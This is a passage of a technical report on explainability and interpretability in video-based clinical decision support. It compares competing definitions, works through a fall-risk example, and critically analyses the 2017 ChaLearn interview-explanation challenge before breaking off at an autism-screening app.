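# Explainability and interpretability in health-care decision support that analyses human behaviour from video

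## What the two terms mean and what the systems do

Some clinical decision-support systems analyse video of a person's behaviour and give a clinician an estimate. The software might use a toddler's behaviour while watching a tablet to estimate the likelihood of autism, a nursing-home resident's face to estimate pain, an infant's kicking to assess whether the movements point to cerebral palsy, or a patient's walk to estimate recovery from a stroke. Such systems can be interpretable or explainable to varying degrees. Roughly, a system is interpretable if a person can follow how it works, and explainable if a person can get an understandable account of why it gave a particular result. Researchers disagree on both definitions, and a few use the terms the other way round.

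Computer-vision researchers call their work on people in images and video "Looking at People". Escalante, Kaya and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining First Impressions*, describe how the field started with tasks that have visible answers, such as recognising a gesture or a face, and then turned to judgements that are not visually evident. Most clinical estimates are of this harder kind. Nobody can check an autism estimate by looking at the picture, as they could check whether a program has found a face. A clinician who has only the estimate therefore has little basis for judging it except the system's past record.

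### From video to advice

The video usually passes through seven steps before it becomes advice. The camera delivers frames, each a grid of pixel values. A detector finds the face or body in every frame. Another model marks keypoints, which are tracked points such as the ankles, hips or corners of the mouth. A set of body keypoints forms a skeleton, a stick figure that moves as the patient moves. For faces, the software may record action units, which are movements such as brow lowering, coded according to the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible facial movements that psychologists use.

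The software uses these positions over time to compute behavioural measures, such as how much the distance between the feet varies from step to step, or how long a child takes to turn round when called by name. Measures like these, which have a plain meaning, are called named features. The model in the strict sense then combines the measures into a score, often a number between 0 and 1, and a threshold may turn the score into a flag. The clinician considers the score alongside the examination, the history and what the family reports, then decides what to do.

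Not every system has all seven links. A deep neural network is a model made of many layers of simple calculations, with sometimes millions of adjustable numbers (parameters). It can compute a score directly from pixels or keypoints, without producing a behavioural measure that anyone could inspect.

A person may be able to follow one step of a system but not the next, though people often call a whole system transparent or a black box. Suppose a gait system adds up two named features with published weights. Anyone can redo the sum, but the features come from ankle keypoints placed by a neural network. If a long coat hid the left ankle for half the walk, nobody can say why the network put the ankle where it did. Another system might draw the skeleton over the video, so that a clinician can quickly see whether it fits the body, but then pass the keypoints to a network with two million parameters,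 whose workings the clinician cannot follow.

These two gaps are not equally serious. Nobody can follow the inner workings of a keypoint detector, but anyone can check its results by eye, frame by frame. There is no similar way to check the final score, at least until the child is old enough for a firm diagnosis or the patient falls.

An open model is also hard to interpret when its inputs have no clear meaning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses the term decomposability for the requirement that every input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. This rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, similarly distinguishes features, such as annual income or a postal code, from raw data such as pixels, which have no meaning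 individually. For example, a clinician learns nothing from the weights in a weighted sum of 500 unnamed numbers that a neural network has extracted from a video, even though the sum is simple in form.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC note in TS 6254, their technical specification on explainability, that the features a model works on need not be the inputs the user supplied, since several layers of processing can lie between them (ISO/IEC, 2025). In these systems the user supplies a video, and a feature such as step width is derived from it through several processing steps. An explanation in terms of step width is therefore only as reliable as those steps.

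The score and the clinician's reasoning can be opaque too. A score of 0.81 means a probability of 81 per cent only if about 81 in 100 people with such scores turn out to have the condition, which somebody has to check. Lipton points out that people can explain their decisions afterwards even though their brains are black boxes.

### Competing definitions

Escalante and colleagues draw the distinction that fits this field most directly. They use "explainability" for mechanisms that give the rationale behind a decision or recommendation, and "interpretability" for how parts of the model's structure influence the recommendation. They consider both decisive in applications that can have serious consequences, such as health care, security and education. They regard some models as inherently explainable and interpretable, including decision trees, which reach an output through a series of simple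 questions. The deep networks that dominate computer vision lack both properties, and the same group ran a competition in 2017 to encourage developers to address this.

Outside this field, the terms are used differently. Lipton had argued two years earlier that interpretability has no agreed technical meaning and covers two separate ideas. These are transparency, which is an understanding of how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which is any useful information people can extract from a trained model, even if they don't understand how it works. What Escalante and colleagues call explainability is roughly half of what Lipton calls interpretability.

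Lipton also argues that no family of models is transparent in itself. The strictest test is simulatability, which a model passes if a person could take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A weighted sum of three measures passes, but one of ten thousand does not, and a compact neural network might well be easier to follow than the larger sum.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain something, or to present it, to a human in understandable terms. Because this definition relies on the word "explain", it does not distinguish interpretability from explainability. They concede that explanation is itself still hard to define formally.

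*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) draws the sharpest distinction between the two terms. It defines an interpretable model as one whose form its designers have constrained so that it is useful to someone or obeys what experts know about the domain. Such a model provides its own explanation. "Explainable" machine learning instead means building a second model afterwards to imitate a black box. Rudin thinks "explanation" is the wrong name for what this second model produces, and that "summary of predictions" or "trend" would mislead fewer people. On this account, explainability is a poor substitute for interpretability, and nobody should need it for high-stakes decisions.

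Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, instead treat explainability as the broader concept and interpretability as part of it. An explanation is interpretable if it is clear (it gives a single rationale, and a similar one for similar cases) and parsimonious (not too complex). It must also have fidelity, which consists of completeness (enough information to compute the output from the input) and soundness (truth to the model). A system counts as explainable if its model is interpretable as it stands, or if the model is not but comes with an interpretable and faithful explanation.

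ISO/IEC also uses explainability as the umbrella term, defining it as a property that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The specification notes that some circles call the same property interpretability. It reserves "intrinsic interpretability" for a model whose own structure contains its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. Access to that structure is not enough, according to the specification, because a structure of millions of parameters is usually not intelligible. An earlier ISO standard on AI terminology, quoted in *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems* by the French telecoms company Orange, defined explainability more narrowly as the property of expressing the important factors behind a result in a way that humans can understand. The newer definition emphasises whether the audience comprehends the reasons.

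The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a widely used framework for managing AI risk, defines the two terms in almost the opposite way to Escalante and colleagues. In the framework's chapter on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability to the meaning of its output in the context of its purpose. Explainability thus answers "how" and interpretability "why", as they also do in Rogha's *Explain to Decide* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decision-making. The medical review *Explainable AI in Healthcare* uses the terms the other way round, with explainability meaning explanations that physicians can understand and interpretability meaning the clarity of the model's inner functioning. NIST is revising its framework, but the changes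 it lists in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) concern references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, so the definitions may well stay the same.

These sources would classify the same output differently. For example, a heatmap can be laid over a video of a patient to mark the regions that influenced a score. Lipton would call this a post-hoc interpretation, while ISO/IEC would place it under explainability. In NIST's usage it serves interpretability, because it describes why a prediction came out as it did, and Rudin would want a different term.

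Most of the disagreement over these terms is about labels, and a reader can manage it with a glossary. The substantive disagreement is over whether an account must be faithful to the model to count as an explanation. Markus and colleagues require this. ISO/IEC allows an explanation for an end user to favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the model's inner workings. Rudin holds that no separate explanation of a black box can be perfectly faithful. A clinician who hears that a system is "explainable" could therefore expect very different things from it, depending on which of these positions is assumed.

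Confusion between the terms makes the medical literature harder to read. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, a review of 33 papers, found that 29 of them raised transparency, explainability or a related concept, and that they did not clearly distinguish the terms. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, and that even its own authors find the literature very difficult to follow. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on clinical decision support, every publication now has to define its terms in detail, which adds still more definitions.

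### Working definitions

From here on, the two terms have meanings close to those used by Escalante and colleagues. *Interpretability* is how well a person can follow, from the model's own structure, how it turns inputs into outputs. *Explainability* is how well a system can give a person an understandable account of why it produced a particular output.

Explainability and interpretability both come in degrees and depend on the person. Leblanc calls the person who assesses interpretability the "judge" and treats the assessment as an opinion, so two judges can differ. A statistician may understand a model with forty terms that a physiotherapist would not.

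A system can have either property without the other. A manufacturer could print the whole formula for a risk score in a technical manual while the screen in the clinic shows only a red flag. The model is then interpretable, but the physiotherapist at the screen gets no explanation. A deep network can come with a heatmap for every video, which gives the user some kind of explanation even though the model is not interpretable.

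A *black-box model* is one whose workings are hidden or too complex for a person to follow. Rudin and ISO/IEC both distinguish these two conditions, which call for different remedies. Publishing a secret formula would let people see how it works, but publishing two million parameters would help hardly anyone understand a model. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. It is often an *attribution*, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A heatmap shows these scores as colours on the picture.

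The working definition of explainability does not require an explanation to be true, whereas the definition by Markus and colleagues does. Separating clarity from truth makes it possible to describe explanations that are clear but wrong, which occur often enough to need describing.

### A fall-risk score and a heatmap

An invented example gives the definitions something to bite on. A camera films patients as they walk, and software computes two named features, each on a scale that starts at 0 for a steady, brisk walker. Step-width variation is how much the sideways distance between the feet changes from step to step. Slowness is what it sounds like. The model is:

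fall-risk score = 2 × step-width variation + 1 × slowness

The software raises a flag when the score reaches 3.

A patient with a step-width variation of 1.5 and a slowness of 0.5 gets a score of 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 3.5 and is flagged. Step-width variation contributed 3.0 to the score and slowness 0.5. If the variation had been 1.2, the score would have been 2.4 + 0.5 = 2.9, with no flag. Lowering slowness alone could not have removed the flag, because even a slowness of 0 leaves a score of 3.0, which is still flagged.

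All of this comes from the formula, without a separate method of explanation. The clinician can also use the formula to see where measurement errors could matter. Here, a change of 0.3 in one measure determines whether the patient is flagged. If poor light makes the ankle keypoints jitter enough to change the measure by that much, the flag may be due more to the lighting than to the patient.

The formula shows that a lower step-width variation would remove the flag, but not whether training the patient to take steadier steps would prevent a fall. Lipton stresses that these models learn associations, with no guarantee that they are causal, and that even a simple weight can be fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

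If a neural network replaces the sum, it takes in the video and outputs 0.81, and an attribution method produces a heatmap in which the legs are red. The same heatmap could result from uneven steps, slow steps, a swollen knee, loose trousers, or a walking frame that stood beside the legs of many fallers in the training videos. It does not show which of these affected the score, or what would have to change, and by how much, for the score to drop. A clinician might still find it reassuring, because the legs are central to walking.

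A heatmap can show which parts of an image a network uses without showing how it uses them. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog, where the heatmap of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". Leblanc repeats a comparison with an estate agent who says that the price of a house depends on the roof and the backyard but doesn't explain how they affect it.

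If the network had taken the two gait measures as inputs instead of pixels, it would still have been a black box, but an attribution could at least have identified by name what mattered. How much an explanation can convey depends on the processing steps before the model as well as on the model itself.

### Who needs which property

Many software systems don't need to be explainable or interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the examples of postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They say a system needs no explanation if its errors have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well and tested the system so thoroughly in real use that they trust it without one. In other cases, they argue, the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, meaning that people cannot write down everything they want from the system and so cannot simply measure whether they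 have got it. Markus and colleagues argue that health care needs explanations because the stakes can be high and because it may be difficult to test a system adequately before it is used with patients.

Developers worry about shortcuts, which are patterns that predict well in the training data for reasons that will not hold in the clinic. In a well-known case that Lipton retells, a model that predicted death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. But if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have received less aggressive treatment, and the pattern would no longer have held. Video offers even more room for shortcuts. For example, if most fallers in a training set walked down a hospital corridor and most of the others crossed a gymnasium,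 a model could use the floor to predict falls.

To catch a shortcut, the developer wants a *global* explanation, which describes how the model produces its outputs in general. An interpretable model provides this directly, since the developer can see and question, for example, a weight that lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma. With a black box, the developer can collect many *local* explanations, each of which covers a single output, and look for a pattern. If a hundred heatmaps repeatedly highlighted the floor, that would be a strong hint that the model relies on a shortcut.

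Bias against a group of patients is harder to detect by reading a model, even an open one. Leblanc observes that leaving out a sensitive variable does not make a model fair, because harmless-looking variables can carry the same information in complicated ways. Slowness, for example, carries information about age. The fall-risk formula shows exactly how slowness affects the score, but the developer has to count errors in each age group to find out whether the system raises more false alarms for people over 80.

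A clinician must decide whether to accept or set aside one output about one patient. ISO/IEC describes a doctor who considers overruling an automated diagnosis because it is atypical, and another who has to tell a patient about a serious illness. Both need a local explanation. Markus and colleagues report that clinicians in one interview study wanted to see which features a prediction used so they could check whether those features were appropriate. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a user at the bedside must understand an explanation quickly, whereas a scientist may have hours.

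Interpretability can help clinicians account for information that the system lacks, which a local explanation may not do. Rudin describes a similar problem for judges, who must combine a secret risk score with circumstances that the score leaves out. If the flagged patient recently twisted an ankle, the clinician can see from the formula that step-width variation contributed 3.0 of the 3.5 points and discount it accordingly. A score of 0.81 and an image with the legs highlighted would not show how much of the score was due to the ankle.

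Explanations can also do harm. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, warn that an explanation may be persuasive yet provide little evidence that the prediction is dependable. The danger is *overreliance*, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. A heatmap over an anatomically sensible region seems likely to cause overreliance, but only experiments with users can show whether it does.

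Patients, or the parents of young patients, often want an explanation so that they can dispute the result. Lipton says this requires clear reasoning based on falsifiable statements, and a natural way to challenge those statements and change the decision if they prove false. "Your son took four seconds to respond to his name" meets the first condition. His mother can reply that his brother was shouting at the time, ask to see the clip and request another test. She could not challenge "The network's output was 0.81" in this way. Markus and colleagues mention the "right to explanation" in European data-protection law as one reason to provide such accounts, although what the law actually requires is a separate subject.

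ISO/IEC allows explanations to be less faithful so that they are easier to understand, which seems doubtful here. The allowance is meant for users who want to know what to do differently, such as loan applicants, and it may be sensible to pick out the factors they can control. A parent who contests an autism score using a simplified explanation may spend the appointment arguing about a behaviour that had no influence on the score. Leblanc, citing other researchers, adds that those who give explanations and those who receive them often have opposing interests, and that the givers can shape explanations to suit their own.

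A regulator has to judge whether the system is safe for everyone on whom clinics will use it, including people unlike those in the trials. No test can cover every case, but an interpretable model lets the regulator reason about the untested ones. In the fall-risk formula, for example, a higher slowness value can never lower any patient's score. Heatmaps could not establish this for the neural network, however many there were, because each one concerns a single video. Still, an interpretable model does not prove that the system is safe. Markus and colleagues argue that explanations cannot guarantee fairness, robustness or any other such quality, and they recommend complementary measures, including reports on data quality and extensive validation on outside data.

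### Measuring explanations and measuring accuracy

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what actually drove the model's output. The explanation of the fall-risk sum is perfectly faithful, because the contributions of 3.0 and 0.5 are the calculation itself. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box cannot be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the black box and make the original unnecessary. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are.

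An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model computes them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the American data, so an outsider could reproduce most of the model's predictions with a rule based on race, even though the model does not use race.

This argument applies most strongly to explanations of a whole model. A local explanation has to be right about only one output, and it could be right there while failing elsewhere. The user still needs some evidence that it is right about that output.

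ISO/IEC distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which gives enough information to choose that decision without assuming anything about what the system used. For example, a description of a patient's shuffling steps could justify flagging the patient even if those steps had nothing to do with why the system raised the flag.

*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the output stays the same. It resembles what Markus and colleagues call clarity. If trimming two frames from a video leaves the score at 0.81 but moves the heatmap's red patch from the legs to the floor, there is reason to doubt at least one of the two heatmaps.

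A stable explanation can still mislead people about what a network has learned. Leblanc reproduces a test in which researchers trained two networks on handwritten digits, one with the correct labels and one with random labels. The two networks produced similar heatmaps for similar inputs, although the one trained on random labels had learned nothing about digits. Someone looking only at its heatmaps could have wrongly concluded that it recognised the shape of a zero.

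Whether an explanation is any use to people takes a further kind of test. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three types:

- Application-grounded: real users do the real task, for instance doctors making diagnoses with and without the explanation.
- Human-grounded: people, often without expertise, do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation.
- Functionally grounded: no people take part, and a formal proxy such as the number of features stands in for quality.

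Proxies take few resources to use. On this account, they are most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that they measure something worthwhile. Only application-grounded evaluation directly tests what a clinic wants to know. Markus and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the benefits of explainability still needed to be proven in practice.

Accuracy is separate from explainability and interpretability, and researchers disagree about whether interpretable models must be less accurate. Common measures of accuracy include *sensitivity*, the share of affected people whom a test flags, and *specificity*, the share of unaffected people whom it does not flag. Suppose the fall-risk system assesses 200 patients, of whom 20 fall during the following year. If it flagged 15 of those 20, its sensitivity is 75 per cent. If it did not flag 144 of the 180 who didn't fall, its specificity is 80 per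 cent. Both figures depend on the threshold for flagging a patient. If the clinic lowers the threshold from 3 to 2, the system will flag at least as many of the patients who fall, and usually more of those who don't.

The *AUC* (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random affected person above a random unaffected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, 20 fallers and 180 non-fallers make 3,600 pairs of one faller and one non-faller. If the faller has the higher score in 2,880 of these pairs, and there are no ties, the AUC is 0.80.

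None of the three gives the probability that a single flag is correct. The system in the example flagged 51 people, of whom 15 fell, so a flagged patient had a 29 per cent chance of falling. Where falls are rarer, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a lower probability.

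## Judging explanations of video interviews: the 2017 ChaLearn challenge

This case concerns job interviews rather than patients, but it is included because a jury scored two video-analysis systems on explainability and model interpretability as separate criteria. ChaLearn, an organisation that runs machine-learning competitions, held the contest in 2017 alongside CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. Escalante and colleagues, who include the organisers and both finalist teams, reported the results. The abstract of the later journal version, *Modeling, Recognizing, and Explaining Apparent Personality from Videos*, omits the first version's reference to health care and presents the work as a study of apparent personality.

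### The clips and their labels

The organisers took 3,060 YouTube videos of people speaking English to a camera and cut them into 10,000 clips of about 15 seconds each. Teams got 6,000 clips for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for the final test, all with transcripts.

About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, supplied the labels. A worker watched two clips and chose which person seemed more friendly, authentic, organised, comfortable and imaginative. The adjectives stood for the "Big Five" personality traits: extroversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (reversed, so a high score means calm) and openness. Finally, the worker chose which person to invite to a job interview. The organisers collected 321,684 such comparisons and fitted a Bradley–Terry–Luce model. It assigns each clip a strength, and the difference between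 two clips' strengths determines how likely a worker is to prefer one to the other. Each clip ended up with six scores between 0 and 1.

The teams therefore had to predict what strangers thought of a person after 15 seconds. Nobody measured the speakers' actual personalities or how well they did a job. Escalante and colleagues say the proper use of such a system is to explain why a biased human assessor rejected a candidate, rather than to reject candidates itself.

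Teams predicted the interview score in the first stage and had to explain their predictions in writing, with optional pictures, in the second. Of the 72 participants who registered, four made valid entries in the first stage, and only two teams finished the second. BU-NKU came from Boğaziçi and Namık Kemal universities in Turkey, and TUD from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands.

### BU-NKU: a decision tree on top of a forest

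Kaya, Gürpınar and Salah describe the BU-NKU system in *Multi-modal Score Fusion and Decision Trees for Explainable Automatic Job Candidate Screening*. The system finds 49 landmarks on the face in each frame, turns the face upright and crops it to 64 by 64 pixels. A deep network, first trained for face recognition and then retrained on emotional expressions, converts each crop into 4,096 numbers. Five statistics, including the average and the slope over time, summarise each number across the clip. The team added 50,112 hand-crafted features describing the texture of the face and how it changes. A second network converts the first frame, including the background, into another 4,096 numbers, and an audio toolkit extracts features based on pitch, energy and similar properties of the voice.

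One regression model then predicts the six scores from the face, and another predicts them from the sound and the scene. A random forest combines their predictions into the final scores by averaging the outputs of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data.

Nobody could trace how this system got from pixels to score, so the team built the explanation separately. They reduced each predicted trait to "high" or "low", depending on whether it was above the training average, and trained a single decision tree to predict "invite" or "do not invite" from these five values. For each clip, the software traces the path through the tree and fills in a template. One sample explanation attributes a woman's invitation to her "high apparent agreeableness and neuroticism impression". Because the neuroticism scale is reversed, this means she seemed relaxed, but a recruiter would understand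 the opposite. The overview by Escalante and colleagues prints the same sentence with "non-neuroticism".

The decision tree splits first on agreeableness, but other traits also affect the outcome. The team's slides, *Multimodal Fusion and Decision Trees for Automatic Explainable Job Candidate Screening* (2017), show several paths. A candidate with high agreeableness and low scores on everything else is not invited. A candidate with low agreeableness and extroversion but high conscientiousness and calm is invited if openness is low and rejected if it is high. The template's explanation for this rejection suggests that the mixture of traits probably doesn't come across as genuine. That may be true, but the branch could also be an accident of a few training clips, and the template would produce the same psychological explanation either way.

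### What a simple model on top can explain

The interview score that won the first stage comes directly from BU-NKU's forest, and the tree plays no part in it. If the forest estimated the five traits and the tree then used them to make the decision, the tree would be a perfectly faithful account of how the traits led to the decision.

The team trained the tree to predict the crowd's interview labels from the forest's trait scores, not to reproduce the forest's interview score, so it is not quite the kind of imitation that Rudin criticises either. If the tree and the forest disagree, the software prints a warning that the candidate "may be re-evaluated" and then explains the tree's answer. This is a sensible precaution, but Kaya and colleagues don't report how often the warning appeared, which a user would want to know to judge how faithful the explanations are.

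Even when the tree and the forest agree, the explanation starts from the traits. A rejected candidate can learn that she seemed disagreeable but not what made her seem so, because the system doesn't explain how it gets from tens of thousands of unnamed numbers to "low agreeableness". Wicaksana (2017), who developed the rival TUD system, makes this objection in *Layered Regression Analysis on Multimodal Approach for Personality and Job Candidacy Prediction*. He also objects to splitting the traits into high and low. Someone just above average gets the same description as someone at the very top, and a tiny change near the average can reverse the decision. This matters more because most of the labels lie close to the average.

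BU-NKU's explanations do contain one statement about the earlier steps, that an impression was "primarily gained from facial features". The software prints this when the face model and the final system put a trait on the same side of the average. Their agreement is poor evidence that the face influenced the result, since the voice could have led to the same one. The team had noticed in preliminary experiments that the face usually carried more weight, but this doesn't show whether it did in a particular clip.

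The organisers also used a simple model to explain the recommendations of their baseline, a deep network. The simple model was a linear regression from the five traits to the interview score, and the explanations named the two traits that contributed most. Conscientiousness had the largest weight in that regression, whereas BU-NKU's tree ranks agreeableness first and conscientiousness third. The two models differ in form, and one used the crowd's trait scores while the other used predicted ones, so neither ranking is necessarily wrong. But a candidate could get a different reason for the same result depending on which simple model the developers chose.

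### TUD: named features and a long report

The TUD team chose inputs that it could describe in ordinary language to recruiters and other people without technical training (Wicaksana and Liem, 2017, *Human-Explainable Features for Job Candidate Screening Prediction*). Software detects 18 action units in the face, such as a raised inner brow or a pulled lip corner, and records how often each occurs and, for all but one, its average and greatest intensity. These measurements give 52 features, and three more describe how much the face moves. The team also used the transcript to calculate the number of words, the number of different words and eight readability indices, which are formulas that estimate how difficult a text is. It hoped that complicated language would indicate something about mental ability, which predicts job performance better than personality does.

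Many of the 65 features overlap. For example, eight readability formulas applied to the same forty-odd words will mostly rise and fall together. The team therefore used principal component analysis, which replaces correlated measures with fewer, uncorrelated components, each a weighted sum of the originals. They did this separately for action units, facial movement, readability and word counts, keeping enough components to preserve 90 per cent of the variation in each group. The system then applied a linear regression to each of the four sets of components and averaged the predictions.

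Every step after the feature extraction is a weighted sum, so anyone with the parameters could combine the steps into a single weighted sum with one constant and 65 weights. They could then work out how many points each feature added to a candidate's score, as with the fall-risk formula.

The report TUD generated doesn't do this. For each feature, it gives the usual range, the candidate's value and the percentile among the 6,000 training clips. For a few influential features in each group, it also indicates whether a higher value typically raises or lowers the overall score. The sample report in Wicaksana's thesis, for a candidate who scored 0.471, runs to several pages, with values to six decimal places. It places the candidate's language at second, fourth or seventh grade level, depending on the formula. It lists the candidate's average facial movement at percentile 0, with the comment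 "this person moves a lot".

Liem and colleagues (2018) explain in *Psychology Meets Machine Learning* that the length was deliberate, because they wanted practitioners to choose for themselves what to read and did not want to hide anything from them. For the same reason, they did not use the weights to select or rank features. Wicaksana concedes that the result may be "somewhat long and overwhelming".

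### How accurate the predictions were

BU-NKU's reported accuracy on the interview score was 0.9209 and TUD's was 0.8877. Both are less impressive than they look, because predicting the average score for everybody gets 0.8817.

The formula that Escalante and colleagues print for this measure can't have produced these figures. It compares a system's error with the error from always predicting the average, so always predicting the average should score zero. (Taken literally, the formula has what looks like a misplaced division by the number of clips and would give 0.9995, which doesn't fit either.) The figures do fit the definition used by Kaya and colleagues, Wicaksana and Liem and colleagues, which is one minus the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the true score.

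On this reading, predicting the average without knowing anything about the candidate gives an error of 0.1183 per clip, compared with 0.0791 for BU-NKU and 0.1123 for TUD. BU-NKU thus reduced the error by about 33 per cent, and TUD by about 5 per cent. BU-NKU extracted far more from the videos than TUD, although their scores differ by only 0.033 on the official scale.

Both figures come from the 2,000 test clips. Escalante and colleagues attribute TUD's to the "training set", but that had 6,000 clips, and the thesis gives the same figure for the test set. TUD had joined too late to enter the first stage formally. After the contest, Wicaksana added voice features and combinations of action units that correspond to emotions, and used a further regression to weight the groups instead of averaging them. This raised the score to 0.8950, removing about 11 per cent of the error. According to Liem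 and colleagues, a neural network that another group trained on similar features scored 0.894, so TUD's choice of features may have lowered its score more than its use of a linear model did. Whether transparent models are less accurate in general is disputed.

The accuracy of BU-NKU's explanatory tree is harder to establish. Kaya and colleagues report that it classified 94.2 per cent of cases correctly as "invite" or "do not invite", but they don't say which clips they used. When Escalante and colleagues tested the BU-NKU system on the same task, it classified 77.1 per cent of the test clips correctly, compared with about half for guessing. The tree receives only five high-or-low ratings from that system, so it could hardly be 17 percentage points more accurate on new clips.

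The 94.2 per cent most likely comes from clips that the team had already used for training. On those clips, the predicted traits would lie close to the crowd's trait scores, which account for 91 per cent of the variation in the interview score. The slides support this explanation, because agreeableness alone gives the right answer there about 81 per cent of the time, which is also better than the full system did on the test clips. So the 94.2 per cent probably reflects how well the tree fitted its training data and does not show how often it would be right about a new candidate.

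### What the jury scored

A jury of invited experts in psychological behaviour analysis, recruitment, machine learning and computer vision rated a small selection of clips. For the validation round, according to the rules in ChaLearn's *2017 Looking at People CVPR/IJCNN Coopetition*, the organisers sorted the clips into ten clusters by their labels and took the clip nearest the centre of each. This method gives a good spread of typical candidates, but it tends to leave out the unusual cases in which an explanation is most likely to go wrong.

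The average scores for the test round, from 0 to 5, were:

| Criterion | BU-NKU | TUD | BU-NKU's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model interpretability | 3.83 | 2.40 | 1.43 |
| Clarity | 4.31 | 3.33 | 0.98 |
| Explainability | 3.58 | 3.23 | 0.35 |
| Soundness | 3.40 | 3.43 | −0.03 |
| Creativity | 2.67 | 3.40 | −0.73 |
| Mean | 3.56 | 3.16 | 0.40 |

TUD's ratings varied more than BU-NKU's on every criterion, most of all on clarity. The difference between the means was not statistically significant, and the organisers declared both teams winners.

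The first row is surprising because the jury gave TUD only 2.40 for interpretability, although a person could in principle work through its model by hand. BU-NKU used two deep networks and a forest, and got 3.83. The wording of the criterion explains much of this difference. Jurors had to say whether the explanations were "useful to understand the functioning of the predictive model". They were rating a text, and BU-NKU's text offered a short rule that seemed to account for the decision. TUD did not report how much any feature had contributed to the score of 0.471.

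As this report uses the terms, the jury's interpretability score is a second score for explainability. TUD's model was fairly interpretable, but the team's report made little use of that. Readers of BU-NKU's report understood the tree but felt that they had understood the model.

No criterion covered faithfulness. "Soundness" came closest, but it measured whether an explanation seemed rational and related to cues that psychologists use, and a false explanation can easily meet both conditions. Creativity had the same weight in the mean as every other criterion, which is odd if the aim is to find out why a system reached its decision. No one tested whether recruiters made better decisions with the explanations than without them. Escalante and colleagues conclude that evaluating explainability requires user studies.

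The contest had two finalists, so it can't show that trees produce better explanations than linear models. The two systems also differed in features, accuracy and text length, and any of these differences could have affected the scores.

### Familiar faces and biased labels

Eighty-four per cent of the test clips came from a video that had also supplied a training clip, so the systems had often been trained on footage of the same person, usually in the same room. Interview scores for clips from one video varied little, with an average standard deviation of 0.064. A program that recognised the speaker and repeated a score from training might have come close to BU-NKU's average error of 0.079. Kaya and colleagues noticed that clips from the same video got very similar scores and identical reasons, and took this as a sign of consistency, but one would expect the same from a system that recognises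 people. In their slides, they call for test sets that share no subjects with the development data.

The systems may have relied little on behaviour. A reduced version of BU-NKU's system, which used only the face and background from a single frame, got 71.15 per cent of the yes-or-no decisions right, compared with 77.1 per cent for the full system with video and sound. A still picture was therefore enough to achieve most of the full system's advantage over guessing.

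The labels may also reflect appearance. Liem and colleagues point out that the favourable adjective was always on the left of the screen and that each trait had just one question, so workers could have clicked on the person they liked better. The clips with the highest and lowest scores make them wonder whether the ratings partly measured youthful attractiveness. If so, trait ratings and invitations are closely linked because both reflect how much workers liked the person, and explaining an invitation by how agreeable someone seems only restates that workers liked them.

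Escalante and colleagues also found differences by gender, ethnicity and age in the crowd's labels. Women had a 56.0 per cent chance of an above-average interview score, compared with 49.5 per cent for men. The chance was 56.2 per cent for Asian speakers, 53.9 per cent for white speakers and 44.4 per cent for African Americans. Among people of working age, women's chances were highest at 19 to 24 and then declined, while men's rose with age. BU-NKU's predictions for the test clips reproduced the age pattern for men and much of it for women, although the predicted peak for women was at 25 to 32.

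The individual correlations were small, but neither system's explanations would have revealed them. A rejected candidate would read that their apparent agreeableness was low, but not that the crowd had rated African Americans slightly lower on that trait. The organisers found the bias by labelling the speakers by hand and comparing groups.

### Later work

More recent research has tried to explain impressions through behaviour that a viewer can find in the video. Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable human-centered traits from head motion and facial expression dynamics*, predict personality and interview ratings from action units, speech features and kinemes, which are elementary head movements. They report that kinemes and action units revealed several behaviours typical of particular traits and could support explanations of the predictions. BU-NKU's explanations went no further than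 traits, whereas an explanation built on kinemes can name a head movement that a recruiter can check by replaying the clip. Replaying it won't show whether the movement is evidence of the candidate's personality.

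## Autism screening from a tablet camera: SenseToKnow

SenseToKnow is an app from Duke University that uses a tablet's camera to estimate whether a toddler is likely to be autistic. Like TUD's interview system, it first measures behaviours and then combines the measurements into a score. TUD's system does this with a weighted sum, but SenseToKnow uses a very large number of small decision trees, so it needs a separate method to explain its scores.

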